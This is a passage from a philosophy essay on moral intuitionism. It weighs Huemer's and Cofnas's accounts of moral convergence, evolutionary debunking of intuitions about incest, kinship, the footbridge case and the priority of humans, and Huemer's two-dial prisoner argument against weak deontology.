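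Huemer's explanation is that some people are slightly less biased than others and notice some of their society's moral errors, though rarely all of them. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but would not extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted toleration for believers, later reformers could more easily include atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to succeed because they argue better and hold more influential positions than their opponents. In his view, small corrections accumulate over centuries, and societies converge on the truth, much as they have in astronomy.

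The claim about reformers is open to doubt. Aristotle was highly influential but defended slavery, and Huemer himself quotes Nietzsche and Zola praising war. People can use intelligence and influence to defend a prejudice as well as to expose one. The trend has also become less steady. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research center, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in its *Democracy Report 2025*, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. Still, many people living under autocratic governments may hold liberal values.

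Cofnas accepts the trend toward liberalism but thinks self-interest, empathy and prosperity explain it. Most people dislike being bullied and will resist if they can. Foragers could unite against a would-be tyrant, and their societies were fairly egalitarian, at least among men. Farming allowed larger populations with rulers and armies, which made resistance harder. When ordinary people later regained some power, they again demanded better treatment. On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to an older arrangement.

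The way rights spread supports Cofnas. The American revolutionaries declared that all men are created equal but kept slaves. The French revolutionaries fought for liberty and equality, then banned women's political clubs. If these men had discovered a truth about human equality, it is odd that they applied it mainly to themselves. Other groups then used the same language to make their own demands. In 1780 an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard someone read aloud from the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Huemer could reply that he predicts this kind of partial progress, as in Locke's case. But self-interest better explains why the first people to see each truth were so often those who would benefit from it.

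Cofnas also doubts that falling violence always reflects new values. The American murder rate fell by about half between the 1990s and 2019, though Americans already disapproved of murder before the decline. He attributes most of the drop to policing and other social controls. As prosperity and better government make violence rarer, people become more sensitive to it and find it easier to empathize with strangers.

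He concludes that convergence supports neither realism nor its denial, because we would expect it either way. In the model, its likelihood ratio is about 1. But Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* argues that the history fits anti-realism better. According to Cofnas, Hopster thinks that countries which trade and share information come to share a moral outlook, and that this outlook is liberal partly by accident. If so, we learn little from the number of countries that agree, because they did not reach their views independently.

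Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks that Cofnas has answered Huemer's argument for one influential kind of realism, but that Cofnas's explanation has a gap. On some views, moral rules are those that everyone has reason to accept for their own good. If such a view is correct, people who bargain out of self-interest could end up with true moral beliefs, provided that everyone has enough power to be heard.

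Self-interest also can't explain why many free people opposed slavery. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved people, and abolitionists handed out drawings of conditions on slave ships. The novel and the drawings worked by informing people who had nothing to gain from abolition. Cofnas says that these people's empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, so realists have to show that it tracks moral truth. They could borrow Sinclair's reply about Jones the torturer. If slavery is wrong because of the suffering it causes, then people who condemn it because they have learned how much suffering it causes are responding to what makes it wrong. This reply assumes that suffering matters morally, but almost every culture agrees that it does, at least when the victims belong to their own group.

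Liberal values have spread less far between countries than within them. Cofnas cites a 2017 poll in which 57% of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% thought it spent too little, although aid took up less than 1% of the federal budget. Most people everywhere seem to think they owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. But people in each country favor a different group, so this isn't the kind of agreement that makes an intuition trustworthy. An American and a Nigerian who both put their own country first disagree about whose needs matter more, and each holds the view we would expect from their upbringing.

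## Should we distrust moral intuitions that evolution would have favored?

In most societies people think that parents owe more to their own children than to a stranger's. Upbringing can't easily explain an intuition this widespread, and Huemer suspects that natural selection does. But natural selection also produced our eyes and our capacity to reason, and we don't usually take that as a reason to distrust them.

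### Why eyesight is different

Huemer answers that natural selection favored accurate eyesight in us because accurate factual beliefs help an animal reach its goals, whereas values determine what those goals are. Accurate beliefs help an animal survive only if its goals are already good for its survival. A gazelle that wanted to meet lions would live longer if it couldn't see them.

Our taste for fat and sugar shows that natural selection can give us goals whether or not they are good. Cosmides, Guzmán and Tooby (2019) write in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* that this taste evolved because fat and sugar signaled calories, which were hard for our ancestors to get. Someone looking at a bowl of ice cream sees correctly where it is, but it appeals to them because calories were once scarce. Eating it too often now that food is plentiful may lead to diabetes.

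The contrast isn't perfect. Selection can favor factual errors if they are less harmful than the alternative. For example, a woman who mistakes her brother for an unrelated man risks more than one who mistakes an unrelated man for her brother, so selection might favor women who see too many men as brothers. Selection also seems to favor accuracy in some judgments about reasons, as it does in eyesight. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, the philosophers Arnon Levy and Yair Levy give the example of the belief that falling temperatures are a reason to expect bad weather. That belief helps people store food at the right time only if it is true.

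Huemer also draws a stronger conclusion than his argument supports. He says that to the extent biology influences our moral intuitions, we should assume it leads us away from the truth. But a process that is indifferent to moral truth will sometimes produce true intuitions by luck. People who cared for their children left more descendants, and caring for one's children may well be good. In the probability model, an influence that is indifferent to truth can lower an intuition's likelihood ratio to 1 but never below it.

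The intuitions Huemer distrusts include stronger duties to kin, loyalty to one's own society, priority for humans and the wrongness of incest. His claim that it is difficult to explain why these should be true is debatable. Parents might owe their children more because they brought them into the world and the children depend on them. To discount an intuition that has a plausible moral rationale, we need evidence that the evolutionary explanation is right, and being able to think of one isn't enough. Researchers have looked for such evidence most thoroughly in the case of incest.

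### Incest

Everyone carries many genes that do harm only if a child inherits a copy from each parent. For each such gene that a woman carries, her brother has a 1/2 chance of carrying it too. Each carrier has a 1/2 chance of passing it on, so a child of theirs would have a 1/8 chance of getting two copies. Cosmides and colleagues estimate that siblings who mate could lose about a quarter of their offspring this way. They also report a 1971 study of women who had children by a brother or father and other children by unrelated men. Death, severe mental disability or a congenital disorder affected 54% of the inbred children and 8.7% of their half-siblings.

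Selection would therefore have favored people who avoided sex with close relatives. People can't see each other's genes, so they needed some other sign of who their relatives were. In 1891 the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together develop a sexual aversion to each other. He thought moral disapproval of other people's incest grew out of this aversion.

In *Does Morality Have a Biological Basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) tested this by asking 186 students in California to rank 19 acts from least to most morally wrong. The acts included brother-sister sex, brother-sister marriage, smoking dope and child molestation. Among the 112 students with an opposite-sex sibling, those who had lived with that sibling longer tended to rank sibling incest as more wrong. The correlation was 0.29 overall and 0.40 for men with sisters. On average, students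 who had lived with an opposite-sex sibling ranked sibling incest about two places higher than those who had one but had never lived with them.

The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations. If growing up in a traditional family makes people stricter, then years spent with a sibling of the same sex should also correlate with strictness, but that correlation was 0.01. The parents' attitudes to sex had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for years together. For thirteen students, the only siblings of the opposite sex were adopted or step-siblings, and among these students the correlation between years together and strictness was 0.61. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. These students knew they weren't related to those siblings, so knowledge of genetic risk can't explain the correlation.

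This is unusually good evidence of an off-track influence. The students were judging people they didn't know, and whether it is wrong for those people to have sex can't depend on how long a student lived with a sister. We can see this without settling how the aversion evolved.

The influence does not look very large, since a correlation of 0.29 means that years together account for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings. But a study like this can detect only influences that vary from person to person. If everyone inherits some aversion to incest regardless of their childhood, that aversion would affect all the rankings equally and wouldn't show up in the correlation. So we can't infer from these figures how likely it is that evolution determined the verdict.

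The finding is also less secure than it first appeared. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a later study, found nearly the reverse. Years spent with a same-sex sibling affected moral judgments of incest, but the study did not find this pattern for years spent with an opposite-sex sibling.

Evidence from Israeli kibbutzim is mixed as well. Children there traditionally grew up in groups of about 15 unrelated peers, who ate, slept and showered together. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel asked people raised this way about sex between members of the same group. In one survey, people who had spent more years in a group were no more likely to call it wrong, but in a second survey they were, with a correlation of 0.34. Cofnas (2020), in *Are Moral Norms Rooted in Instincts?*, points out that people in the second survey still ranked sex between peers as less wrong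 than speeding on the highway, and sex between siblings as far worse than either. Growing up together had not led them to object seriously to sex between peers. He also cites interviews with people raised on kibbutzim in which just over half recalled a moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer.

Cofnas prefers a different explanation of the taboo. In a small band, a disabled child could be a burden on everyone, so people who noticed that inbred children were often unhealthy had a reason to forbid incest. Later generations may have kept the rule and forgotten the reason. If so, the taboo began as a response to a real harm, but it would still be poor evidence that incest is wrong for couples who can't have children, because they don't risk that harm.

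### Does the aversion track real risks?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tested the intuition that incest is wrong with a story about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who have sex once. They both consent and enjoy it, use contraception and tell nobody. Many people say it was wrong even after they run out of reasons.

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks these intuitions may reflect something real. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that our feelings come from a flexible learning system and are not fixed responses to stimuli. People may have learned that sex between siblings can seriously damage them and their families, even if they can't say how they know. Nothing went wrong for Mark and Julie, but they couldn't have been sure it wouldn't. For the same reason, we condemn drunk drivers even when they get home safely.

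If Railton is right, the intuition is good evidence that sibling incest is usually wrong, but weaker evidence that it would be wrong if there really were no risk. This reading of the story is sensible because people may not believe the story's claim that nobody could get hurt.

His account does not easily explain the findings of Lieberman and colleagues, though. People with a brother and people with a sister can both learn how much a sibling relationship matters and how easily it could go wrong. A system that had learned about risks to strangers should not make men's verdicts harsher merely because they lived with a sister for longer. Learning also needs feedback, and few people have seen how an affair between siblings turned out.

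*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* objects more broadly that even if moral intuitions come from a sophisticated learning system, philosophers who rely on an intuition still need to give a reason to trust it. This is because a system can be very good at learning what will upset people without being good at learning what is wrong.

We should therefore give much less weight to the intuition that harmless incest is wrong. Several plausible sources of the intuition, including aversion formed in childhood and an old rule meant to prevent unhealthy children, would make harmless incest seem wrong whether or not it was. This reason for discounting the intuition doesn't depend on evolution fully explaining it, which no one has shown. The objections to incest where one sibling has power over the other, or where there might be children, don't rest on this intuition.

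### Killing at close quarters

In the trolley cases, about 70% of people would turn the trolley onto the side track, but only about 30% would push the man off the footbridge, according to Bioethics Today's *In Defense of Intuition*. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that we react differently because our ancestors faced hand-to-hand violence for a very long time and selection gave us a strong negative response to it. On his account, killing with a railway switch arouses no such response because it has only recently become possible.

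Singer uses this suggestion in an argument against relying on the footbridge intuition:

1. Pushing the man seems worse than turning the trolley because pushing sets off an inherited alarm about close-range violence.
2. The alarm evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.
3. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago or only two hundred.
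4. So the contrast between our reactions is no evidence that pushing is worse.

Singer and Greene see the footbridge case as bearing on deontology in general, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. The case is one of deontologists' main examples. Greene calls deontology "a kind of moral confabulation", meaning that its theories are invented justifications for emotional reactions.

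Singer's third step is a moral intuition, as Huemer would point out, but a very plausible one. A deontologist can accept it and reject the first step. The two cases differ in more than distance. The man on the footbridge is used to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track is not, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. If our alarm responds to using a person as a tool, it may be responding to something that matters morally. Victor Kumar and Joshua May see a general dilemma for debunkers, who need to find an influence on our intuitions that is both powerful and clearly irrelevant.

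Another trolley-style case may count against Greene's explanation. You are getting off a bus behind another man when you see terrorists with bombs about to rush in. You could push the man into them and set off the bombs early. Bioethics Today reports that about 70% of people would do it, although it involves the same kind of push as the footbridge case, so closeness alone doesn't determine people's verdicts. But the case isn't a clean test, because the man in front would probably die anyway, whereas the man on the footbridge is in no danger unless you push him.

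Greene's evolutionary story is also too simple as it stands. Selection would not have favored an alarm about all close-range violence. Cosmides and colleagues note that killing a man from a rival group could help the killer's family reproduce, while killing a member of one's own band rarely did. People's feelings seem to follow the same distinction, since people in many societies have praised men who killed outsiders and condemned those who killed companions. To explain our reaction to the footbridge case, Greene would have to add that we treat the stranger there as a member of our own group.

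But suppose he is right about the alarm. If it never developed to respond to railway switches, its silence is no evidence that turning the trolley is acceptable. Our calm about turning the trolley might then be as much an accident of history as our horror at pushing the man. Someone could accept Singer's first three steps and conclude that both acts are wrong.

Discounting our alarm at close-range violence leaves the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which that alarm could not have produced. Deontologists accept this judgment too, but they deny that it settles what we may do to the one person. Singer needs a further argument to show that it does. He often appeals to universal benevolence, which evolution would not obviously have favored. His argument about the footbridge can at most remove an objection to utilitarianism.

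The evolutionary premise adds little to the argument here. Brain-imaging studies by Greene and others suggest that we use different processes for different moral dilemmas, some more emotional than others. These studies are evidence about how people judge today, and their results would be the same if people had learned their horror of pushing someone in childhood. If experiments show that mere physical contact makes an act seem worse, we already have a reason to discount that reaction if contact doesn't matter morally, and if contact does matter, the reaction's evolutionary origin won't discredit it.

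### Priority to humans

Most people think that human suffering matters far more than equally bad suffering in a pig. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that this belief is unjustified because it comes largely from tribalism, the tendency to favor members of one's own group. Tribalism would lead us to think that humans matter more whether or not they do.

Tribalism probably has deep evolutionary roots. Tooby and Cosmides (2010) write in *Groups in Mind* that war is older than our species and occurs in every region of the world. People who formed strong alliances would have done better in these conflicts than people who treated friends and enemies alike.

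Disagreement between human groups also makes it clear that tribalism is unreliable. If two nations each think their own people matter more, at least one is wrong, and we can know this without deciding which. We can't check intuitions about species this way, because we can't ask pigs whether they think pigs matter more. Everyone we can ask is human, so their agreement that humans matter more has the same weakness as the landlords' agreement about rent control.

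It is less clear that tribalism explains our attitude to other species. Our ancestors' enemies were other humans, so selection would have favored loyalty to a band or an alliance, not to humanity. Tribal people might well care more about their own dogs than about enemy soldiers. To defend the argument, Jaquet's supporters need to say that people can become tribal about new groups, as they do about nations and football clubs. This is plausible, but evidence about ancient warfare can't establish it.

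People might instead value humans more than pigs because humans have richer mental lives, with long-term plans and complicated relationships. Someone who responds to those differences isn't merely favoring their own group. We can tell the two explanations apart by asking about humans who lack these abilities. Many people think that a newborn baby, or an adult with a very severe cognitive disability, still matters far more than a pig with similar or greater abilities. Group loyalty explains that reaction better than mental capacity does, although protectiveness toward babies may explain part of it.

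This suggests we have reason to distrust the intuition that being human matters in itself. We can still judge that killing a human is usually worse than killing a pig, because that judgment may rest on what the human stands to lose. Self-interest is a second reason to distrust the intuition, since most people eat meat. Jaquet has also linked it to the discomfort of eating animals while caring about them. Experiments support the influence of this discomfort more directly than that of tribalism, although the measured effects on how much mind people attribute to animals were small.

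### Are the evolutionary explanations true?

Kahane calls the causal premise of evolutionary debunking arguments an extremely ambitious empirical claim, but many philosophers take it for granted and argue only about what would follow from it. Levy and Levy examine the two best-known versions. Joyce proposes that selection gave us a capacity for moral judgment because people who saw cooperation as a duty could better resist the temptation to cheat. Street proposes that selection shaped what we value by giving us basic tendencies that later influenced our moral beliefs.

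Levy and Levy suggest supporting a hypothesis of this kind by looking for a trait that nearly everyone has, that develops in much the same way in all children, and that has its own machinery in the brain. They find little such evidence for morality. Early research by Elliot Turiel and others suggested that American children can distinguish moral rules from conventions at about age three. Later studies found that some children don't make this distinction until their teens, and that Indians treated as moral many rules about food and clothing that Americans regarded as conventions. Imaging studies have found no brain region that is active in all moral judgments and only in them.

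They also doubt that moral views are universal enough to support Street's argument. Nearly every society restricts harm, but societies disagree about whom one may harm and when. Many traditional societies had no rule about sibling incest, and for over two centuries commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred to marry their siblings. They add, as Huemer did about liberal reforms, that attitudes to slavery and women have changed too quickly for natural selection to explain.

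These doubts weaken arguments against all of morality more than they weaken Huemer's. Natural selection could have shaped our reaction to incest even if it did not produce a general moral sense. Cosmides and colleagues argue that people have separate systems for different kinds of social life, such as helping relatives, sharing food and fighting enemies, rather than a single moral faculty. If they are right, it is unsurprising that moral judgment has no brain region of its own. Their view would also fit revisionary intuitionism, because intuitions with separate sources can deserve different discounts.

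Huemer is more vulnerable to Levy and Levy's complaint that debunkers tend to select beliefs that would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Many people also believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, and these beliefs would not obviously have helped anyone reproduce. Few people believe that contraception is wrong or that a man may kill his stepchildren, although these beliefs would have helped. If we count only the matches, almost any set of beliefs could look like a product of evolution. An intuition's fit with reproductive success is good evidence of an evolutionary origin only if intuitions from other sources would seldom fit so well.

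Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, thinks we may never know how morality evolved. We have little information about our ancestors' minds and surroundings, and there may be plausible explanations that nobody has thought of yet. The biologist Francisco Ayala has already proposed one alternative, that morality is a by-product of general intelligence. On his account, our ancestors needed to foresee the results of their actions, for instance when they made tools, and to compare those results and choose between them. These abilities also let them think about right and wrong. This account suits moral realists better, because many of them believe we discover moral truths by general reasoning.

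Isserow finds problems with all these accounts, including Ayala's, and recommends suspending judgment between them. She does not think this leaves moral knowledge safe. She argues that if we can't tell whether our moral faculties came from a process that would mislead us, that uncertainty may itself be a reason for doubt.

The probability model partly supports this worry. Suppose there is a 10% chance that evolution fixed everyone's verdict on some question, and that people would otherwise judge independently and be right 80% of the time. One person's intuition still has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. But if ten people agree, their agreement, which would otherwise be overwhelming evidence, has a ratio of only about 2. A speculative evolutionary explanation can therefore greatly weaken an appeal to universal agreement while only slightly weakening one person's intuition. Isserow would object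 to the 10% figure, since she doubts that we can assign any definite probability. But we would need to be extremely confident that there was no shared bias to treat the agreement of all humanity as overwhelming evidence.

An intuition isn't necessarily more trustworthy if culture explains it instead of evolution. Levy and Levy think that culture mostly determines what people believe about morality, and that cultural learning may be sensitive to truth. They point to its success in science, but there, unlike in ethics, people from any culture can check the predictions. If local custom explains a prohibition better than natural selection does, the prohibition may still come from an influence that doesn't track the truth.

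### From an inherited tendency to a belief

Even a well-supported account of how a tendency evolved may not explain why someone now holds a moral belief. Biologists distinguish the pressures that produced a trait from the mechanism that causes behavior today. Cosmides and colleagues give the example of a mother's love. Mothers who loved their children had more surviving descendants, which helps explain why mothers love their children now. But a mother doesn't love her child because she wants to spread her genes. She might believe that she ought to care for the child because of her love, her upbringing or her thoughts about what children need.

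The theory of kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread when

rB > C,

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2. Suppose that some meat would let me raise one more child or let my sister raise three more. If I give it to her, the gene gains 1.5 copies on average through her children for every copy it would have gained through mine. If she could raise fewer than two more children, the gene would do better if I kept the meat.

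This may explain why I want to help my sister, but it doesn't yet explain the moral principle that everyone should put their own family first. As Cofnas observes, if I instinctively favor my children, I should want other people to favor my children too, not their own. The principle also applies to relatives we may not instinctively care about. Someone can think they owe more to a cousin they have barely met than to a classmate they grew up with, even though they feel much more for the classmate.

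Strong desires do not always produce rules that favor them. Cofnas notes that all nomadic foragers have rules against some kinds of favoritism toward family. An ant can help its relatives without thinking that it ought to, and Levy and Levy add that models like Hamilton's explain behavior and do not include beliefs.

Cosmides and colleagues mention a proposal that might fill this gap, namely that people promote moral rules that would make it easier to get what they want. For example, parents who want to favor their own children might all agree to a rule that lets every parent do so. Natural selection would then explain the desire, and self-interested bargaining would explain the rule. But someone might also accept the rule because they can see that children do better when particular adults are responsible for them. That would be a reason for the rule, even if the person noticed it only because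 they loved their own children.

The incest studies are valuable because researchers tried to observe this last step, which the evidence for the other intuitions doesn't cover. They identified a sign of kinship that an evolved system might use, then checked whether people's moral judgments varied with it while other influences stayed the same.

| Intuition | What researchers have found | What remains speculative |
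|---|---|---|
| Sibling incest is wrong | Some moral judgments vary with years spent living with a sibling, but results conflict | Whether this aversion produced the general taboo |
| We owe more to our kin | People help siblings more when there are stronger signs of kinship, such as a longer childhood together | How the wish to help becomes a belief about everyone's duties |
| Pushing the man is worse than turning the trolley | People judge the two cases differently in many countries | Whether ancient violence explains the difference |
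| Humans matter more than animals | People favor their own groups and have done so throughout history | Whether the same tendency makes us favor our species |

The evidence about kin is stronger than that about the footbridge or animals. Cosmides and colleagues report that six further samples, from the United States, Argentina, Belgium and a Carib farming society, showed the same link between signs of kinship and willingness to help siblings. But willingness to help is not a moral intuition, since a person could feel closer to a sibling and still think that a stranger in greater need had the better claim to help.

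Huemer's rule about reproduction considers only whether an intuition favors behavior that would have spread our ancestors' genes. By that standard, all four intuitions are about equally suspect, though the footbridge intuition fits less neatly. If we also consider the evidence, we should discount the intuition about harmless incest most. The belief that parents owe more to their own children deserves a smaller discount, because there are good reasons for it that anyone can examine. Those reasons support feeding and raising one's own child. They give much less support to buying that child a luxury with money that would save a stranger's life, so someone who thinks the purchase is permissible is relying more heavily on the intuition that evolution would have favored.

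## Are abstract principles more trustworthy than verdicts about cases?

The intuitions about incest, kin and the footbridge concern particular acts or familiar kinds of act. Huemer expects evolution and culture to distort intuitions like these more than intuitions about very general principles.

He sorts moral intuitions into three levels. A concrete intuition is about one situation, such as the child in the pond. A mid-level intuition is about a kind of act, for example that we should keep promises. An abstract intuition is about morality as a whole, for example that the right act always has the best consequences, or that we must never treat people as mere means.

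Intuitionists have long disagreed about which level of generality to trust most. Sidgwick preferred abstract intuitions, Ross mid-level ones, and Jonathan Dancy concrete ones. It isn't obvious why an intuition's generality should affect how likely it is to be true, but Huemer argues that intuitions at each level are prone to different mistakes.

### The error each level invites

Emotion is more likely to influence concrete and mid-level intuitions than abstract ones. The claim that killing deformed babies is acceptable horrifies many people. Few feel anything about Tooley's principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it, although Tooley used it to defend infanticide.

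Evolution and culture are also more likely to have shaped our verdicts about cases than our intuitions about abstract principles. Selection would have favored specific behavior, such as protecting one's children, and our distant ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. A society has detailed rules about whom people may marry and how they should greet a stranger. But it is very unclear whether our society accepts Kant's categorical imperative, so we can hardly have learned what to think of it from our upbringing.

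Abstract intuitions have a different weakness, which Huemer calls overgeneralization. We tend to judge a claim about all cases by the typical ones that come to mind. For example, it seems plausible that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins, Lefty and Righty, both fire at an informer, and Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him. Lefty's shot caused the death, but without it Righty's bullet would have killed the informer anyway.

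Most people give up the principle about causation as soon as they hear this case. Philosophers have refuted many other tempting generalizations in the same way, so Huemer thinks we should be a little suspicious of a general claim even before anyone has found a counterexample.

Mid-level moral rules are prone to both bias and overgeneralization. The belief that adultery is wrong may come from emotion, culture or evolution. We may also accept it because we are thinking of a typical affair and overlooking cases such as a couple who separated years ago but never divorced. Saying that adultery is usually wrong allows for exceptions but doesn't identify them.

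Overgeneralization makes general claims seem true when they have exceptions. Because this bias has a known direction, as self-interest does, we can include it in the probability model. If there is an even chance that a principle would seem true to us whether or not it had exceptions, its seeming true has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the landlord's verdict on rent control. An abstract intuition can therefore be weak evidence even if emotion doesn't influence it.

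The assassin case also shows that a concrete intuition can be very reliable. We trust our verdict that Lefty killed the informer more than the general principle, and nothing in our upbringing or interests pushes us toward that verdict. Huemer accepts that how far to trust an intuition depends on its content as well as its level of generality.

### Formal intuitions

The abstract intuitions that Huemer trusts most are the formal ones, which don't call anything in particular good or bad but constrain how moral judgments fit together. His examples include:

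- If one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. This is the transitivity of "better than".
- If two things are exactly alike in all non-evaluative respects, they are morally alike.
- If A is permissible, and B is permissible for someone who does A, then doing both is permissible.
- If it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, then it is wrong to do both.

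It is hard to see how self-interest, culture or evolution would have led anyone to believe principles such as the transitivity of "better than". Huemer also thinks we don't accept these principles just by surveying typical cases, because we seem to see why they must be true, given what "better" and "permissible" mean. He points to how we react to proposed counterexamples. Nobody finds the story of Lefty and Righty paradoxical, but when a philosopher describes a case in which "better than" seems not to be transitive, people call it a paradox rather than simply dropping the principle.

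One principle on this list, that two wrong acts are wrong together, fails his own test, however. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, describes a man named Sam who has to defuse a bomb by cutting a red wire and a blue wire at the same time. If he cuts only one, the bomb will kill him and several bystanders. It would be wrong to cut the red wire alone and wrong to cut the blue wire alone, but it isn't wrong to cut both. The principle was an overgeneralization, and Huemer repairs it by adding a condition, so that doing both A and B is wrong if A is wrong and B would still be wrong *given that one does A*. Once Sam is cutting the red wire, he ought to cut the blue one, so the repaired principle doesn't imply that cutting both is wrong.

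The sense that a counterexample is paradoxical doesn't guarantee that the principle is true, either. Early set theory had an axiom that every condition picks out a set, which seems as abstract and unemotional as any principle could be. It implies that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. The axiom is therefore false, even though people call this result a paradox. Our reaction to a counterexample shows how firmly we hold a principle, not how likely we are to be right about it.

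Formal intuitions still deserve more weight than a verdict that a known bias would produce. How much more weight they deserve matters a great deal to Huemer's boldest use of them, an argument against a widely held part of common-sense morality.

### Can two wrongs make a right?

Suppose I am driving two dying people to the hospital and can get there in time only by running over a child in the road. Most people think I must not do it, although it would save two people and kill one. Huemer calls the principle behind this judgment weak deontology. It holds that some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they produce a somewhat greater benefit for others. The principle is weak because it leaves open whether I may run over the child to reach a nuclear bomb in time to disarm it. It also doesn't specify which ways of harming people are wrong, so almost every deontologist can accept it.

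The trouble comes from a case in Huemer's 2009 paper. Mary works in a prison where machines are unjustly torturing two prisoners. She can't turn the machines off, but she can turn two dials. The first dial increases the first prisoner's pain and reduces the second prisoner's pain by twice as much. The second dial does the same with the prisoners swapped. Mary turns one and then the other.

| Act | Effect on first prisoner | Effect on second prisoner |
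|---|---|---|
| A1: turn the first dial | −1 | +2 |
| A2: turn the second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

The argument against weak deontology goes as follows:

1. If it is wrong to do A1, and wrong to do A2 given that one does A1, then it is wrong to do both.
2. If weak deontology is true, A1 is wrong, because it tortures the first prisoner more in order to spare the second.
3. If weak deontology is true, A2 is wrong even after A1, because it tortures the second prisoner more in order to spare the first.
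4. So if weak deontology is true, it is wrong to turn both dials.
5. It isn't wrong to turn both dials, because both prisoners suffer less and nobody else is affected.
6. So weak deontology is false.

Consequentialists avoid the problem because they add up the effects. Turning either dial produces a net benefit of 1, so it is right to turn either, and turning both produces a net benefit of 2.

A deontologist might deny that turning both dials is an act with its own moral status. Huemer responds with another formal principle, that whether some behavior is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one act or two. He compares this to Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who thought heavy objects fall faster than light ones. On Aristotle's view, a musket ball and a cannonball tied together should fall faster than the cannonball alone if we count them as one heavier object, but more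 slowly if we count them as two, because the musket ball would hold the cannonball back. How fast a theory predicts things will fall shouldn't depend on how we count them. Similarly, if a single dial had reduced both prisoners' pain by 1, Mary could clearly have turned it, so the principle implies that she may turn two dials that together have the same effect.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Deontologists would generally condemn Mary if she turned only the first dial, and few would want to say that she must leave both prisoners in greater pain. They therefore need to explain why turning the second dial is acceptable once she has turned the first.

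### How a deontologist can answer

One explanation is that each prisoner would presumably consent to Mary turning the dial that hurts him if she also turns the other. Huemer replies that a prisoner might refuse under any conditions, because he doesn't deserve to be tortured at all and would like Mary to turn only the dial that helps him. If both prisoners refuse, a rule requiring consent would make Mary leave them both in greater pain, even though each would rather she turned both dials than neither.

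Another explanation is that the second prisoner is still suffering less than he was at the start, so Mary hasn't harmed him. Huemer answers with the case of Jane, a sadist who finds a torture machine that is losing power. She turns up the current so that the victim's pain falls more slowly. Jane is clearly torturing him, even though his pain is still falling. The comparison isn't decisive, because Mary made the pain fall and Jane didn't. *The biggest problem with deontology*, an online essay, has a version of Mary's case with money that makes the difference easier to see. One computer program takes $1 from A and gives $2 to B, and another takes $1 from B and gives $2 to A. Anyone who runs both leaves A and B each a dollar richer, and it would be odd to accuse that person of two thefts.

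The deontologist could turn this thought into a rule: a harm isn't the forbidden kind if it is a necessary part of a set of acts that leaves everyone better off. Huemer says this suggestion initially looks the most promising, but he thinks it is ad hoc. He imagines that Mary turns only the first dial and then quits her job. Ten years later, in a different prison, she happens to find the same two prisoners in the same situation and turns only the second dial. Deontologists would normally say she acted wrongly both times. If so, Huemer argues, they should say the same when only one second separates the two turns.

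But the cases differ in more than the length of the gap. A person who turns both dials in a row may have planned from the start to help both prisoners, and may have been unwilling to turn the first dial without the second. In the ten-year version, Mary has no such plan and sacrifices one man and later, by coincidence, the other. Many deontologists already think intentions affect whether a harm is permissible, so they have a reason to treat these cases differently that doesn't depend on how many acts Mary performed.

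Huemer anticipates part of this by stipulating that Mary would have turned each dial even without turning the other. A deontologist could reply that such a Mary does act wrongly, and that the prisoners are lucky her wrongs cancel out. That is harder to accept, because the two men benefit just as much as they would if she had planned it. The answer also implies that if Mary forgot whether she or another guard had turned the first dial, she might need to find out before touching the second. Huemer finds this very implausible.

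A newer variant removes the plan. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* describes two perpetrators who are each ready to reduce one victim's pain by two units at the expense of one more unit for the other victim. Neither can act unless you press a button. If you press it, both victims' pain falls from level 3 to level 2, so pressing it seems right. But according to deontologists, each perpetrator acts wrongly, and it seems wrong to do something whose only effect is to enable two serious wrongs. The essay supports this principle with the example of buying a scalpel for a doctor who will use it to kill one patient and save five. But someone dies because of the scalpel, whereas nobody is worse off because of the button. A deontologist could say that enabling wrongs is wrong only if they leave a victim worse off overall, which would allow pressing the button.

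Making exceptions for whatever benefits everyone also creates problems. Suppose there are three people in suitcases, one above a trolley track and two on it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the top suitcase onto the track would save the other two and reduce each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Some deontologists would allow this because it is in everyone's interest given what they know. Kowalczyk (2023), in *People in Suitcases*, argues that this position faces serious problems when someone has to make several decisions over time. Mary's two dials create a similar difficulty, because an act that is acceptable as part of a sequence may not seem acceptable on its own.

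### Is "better than" transitive?

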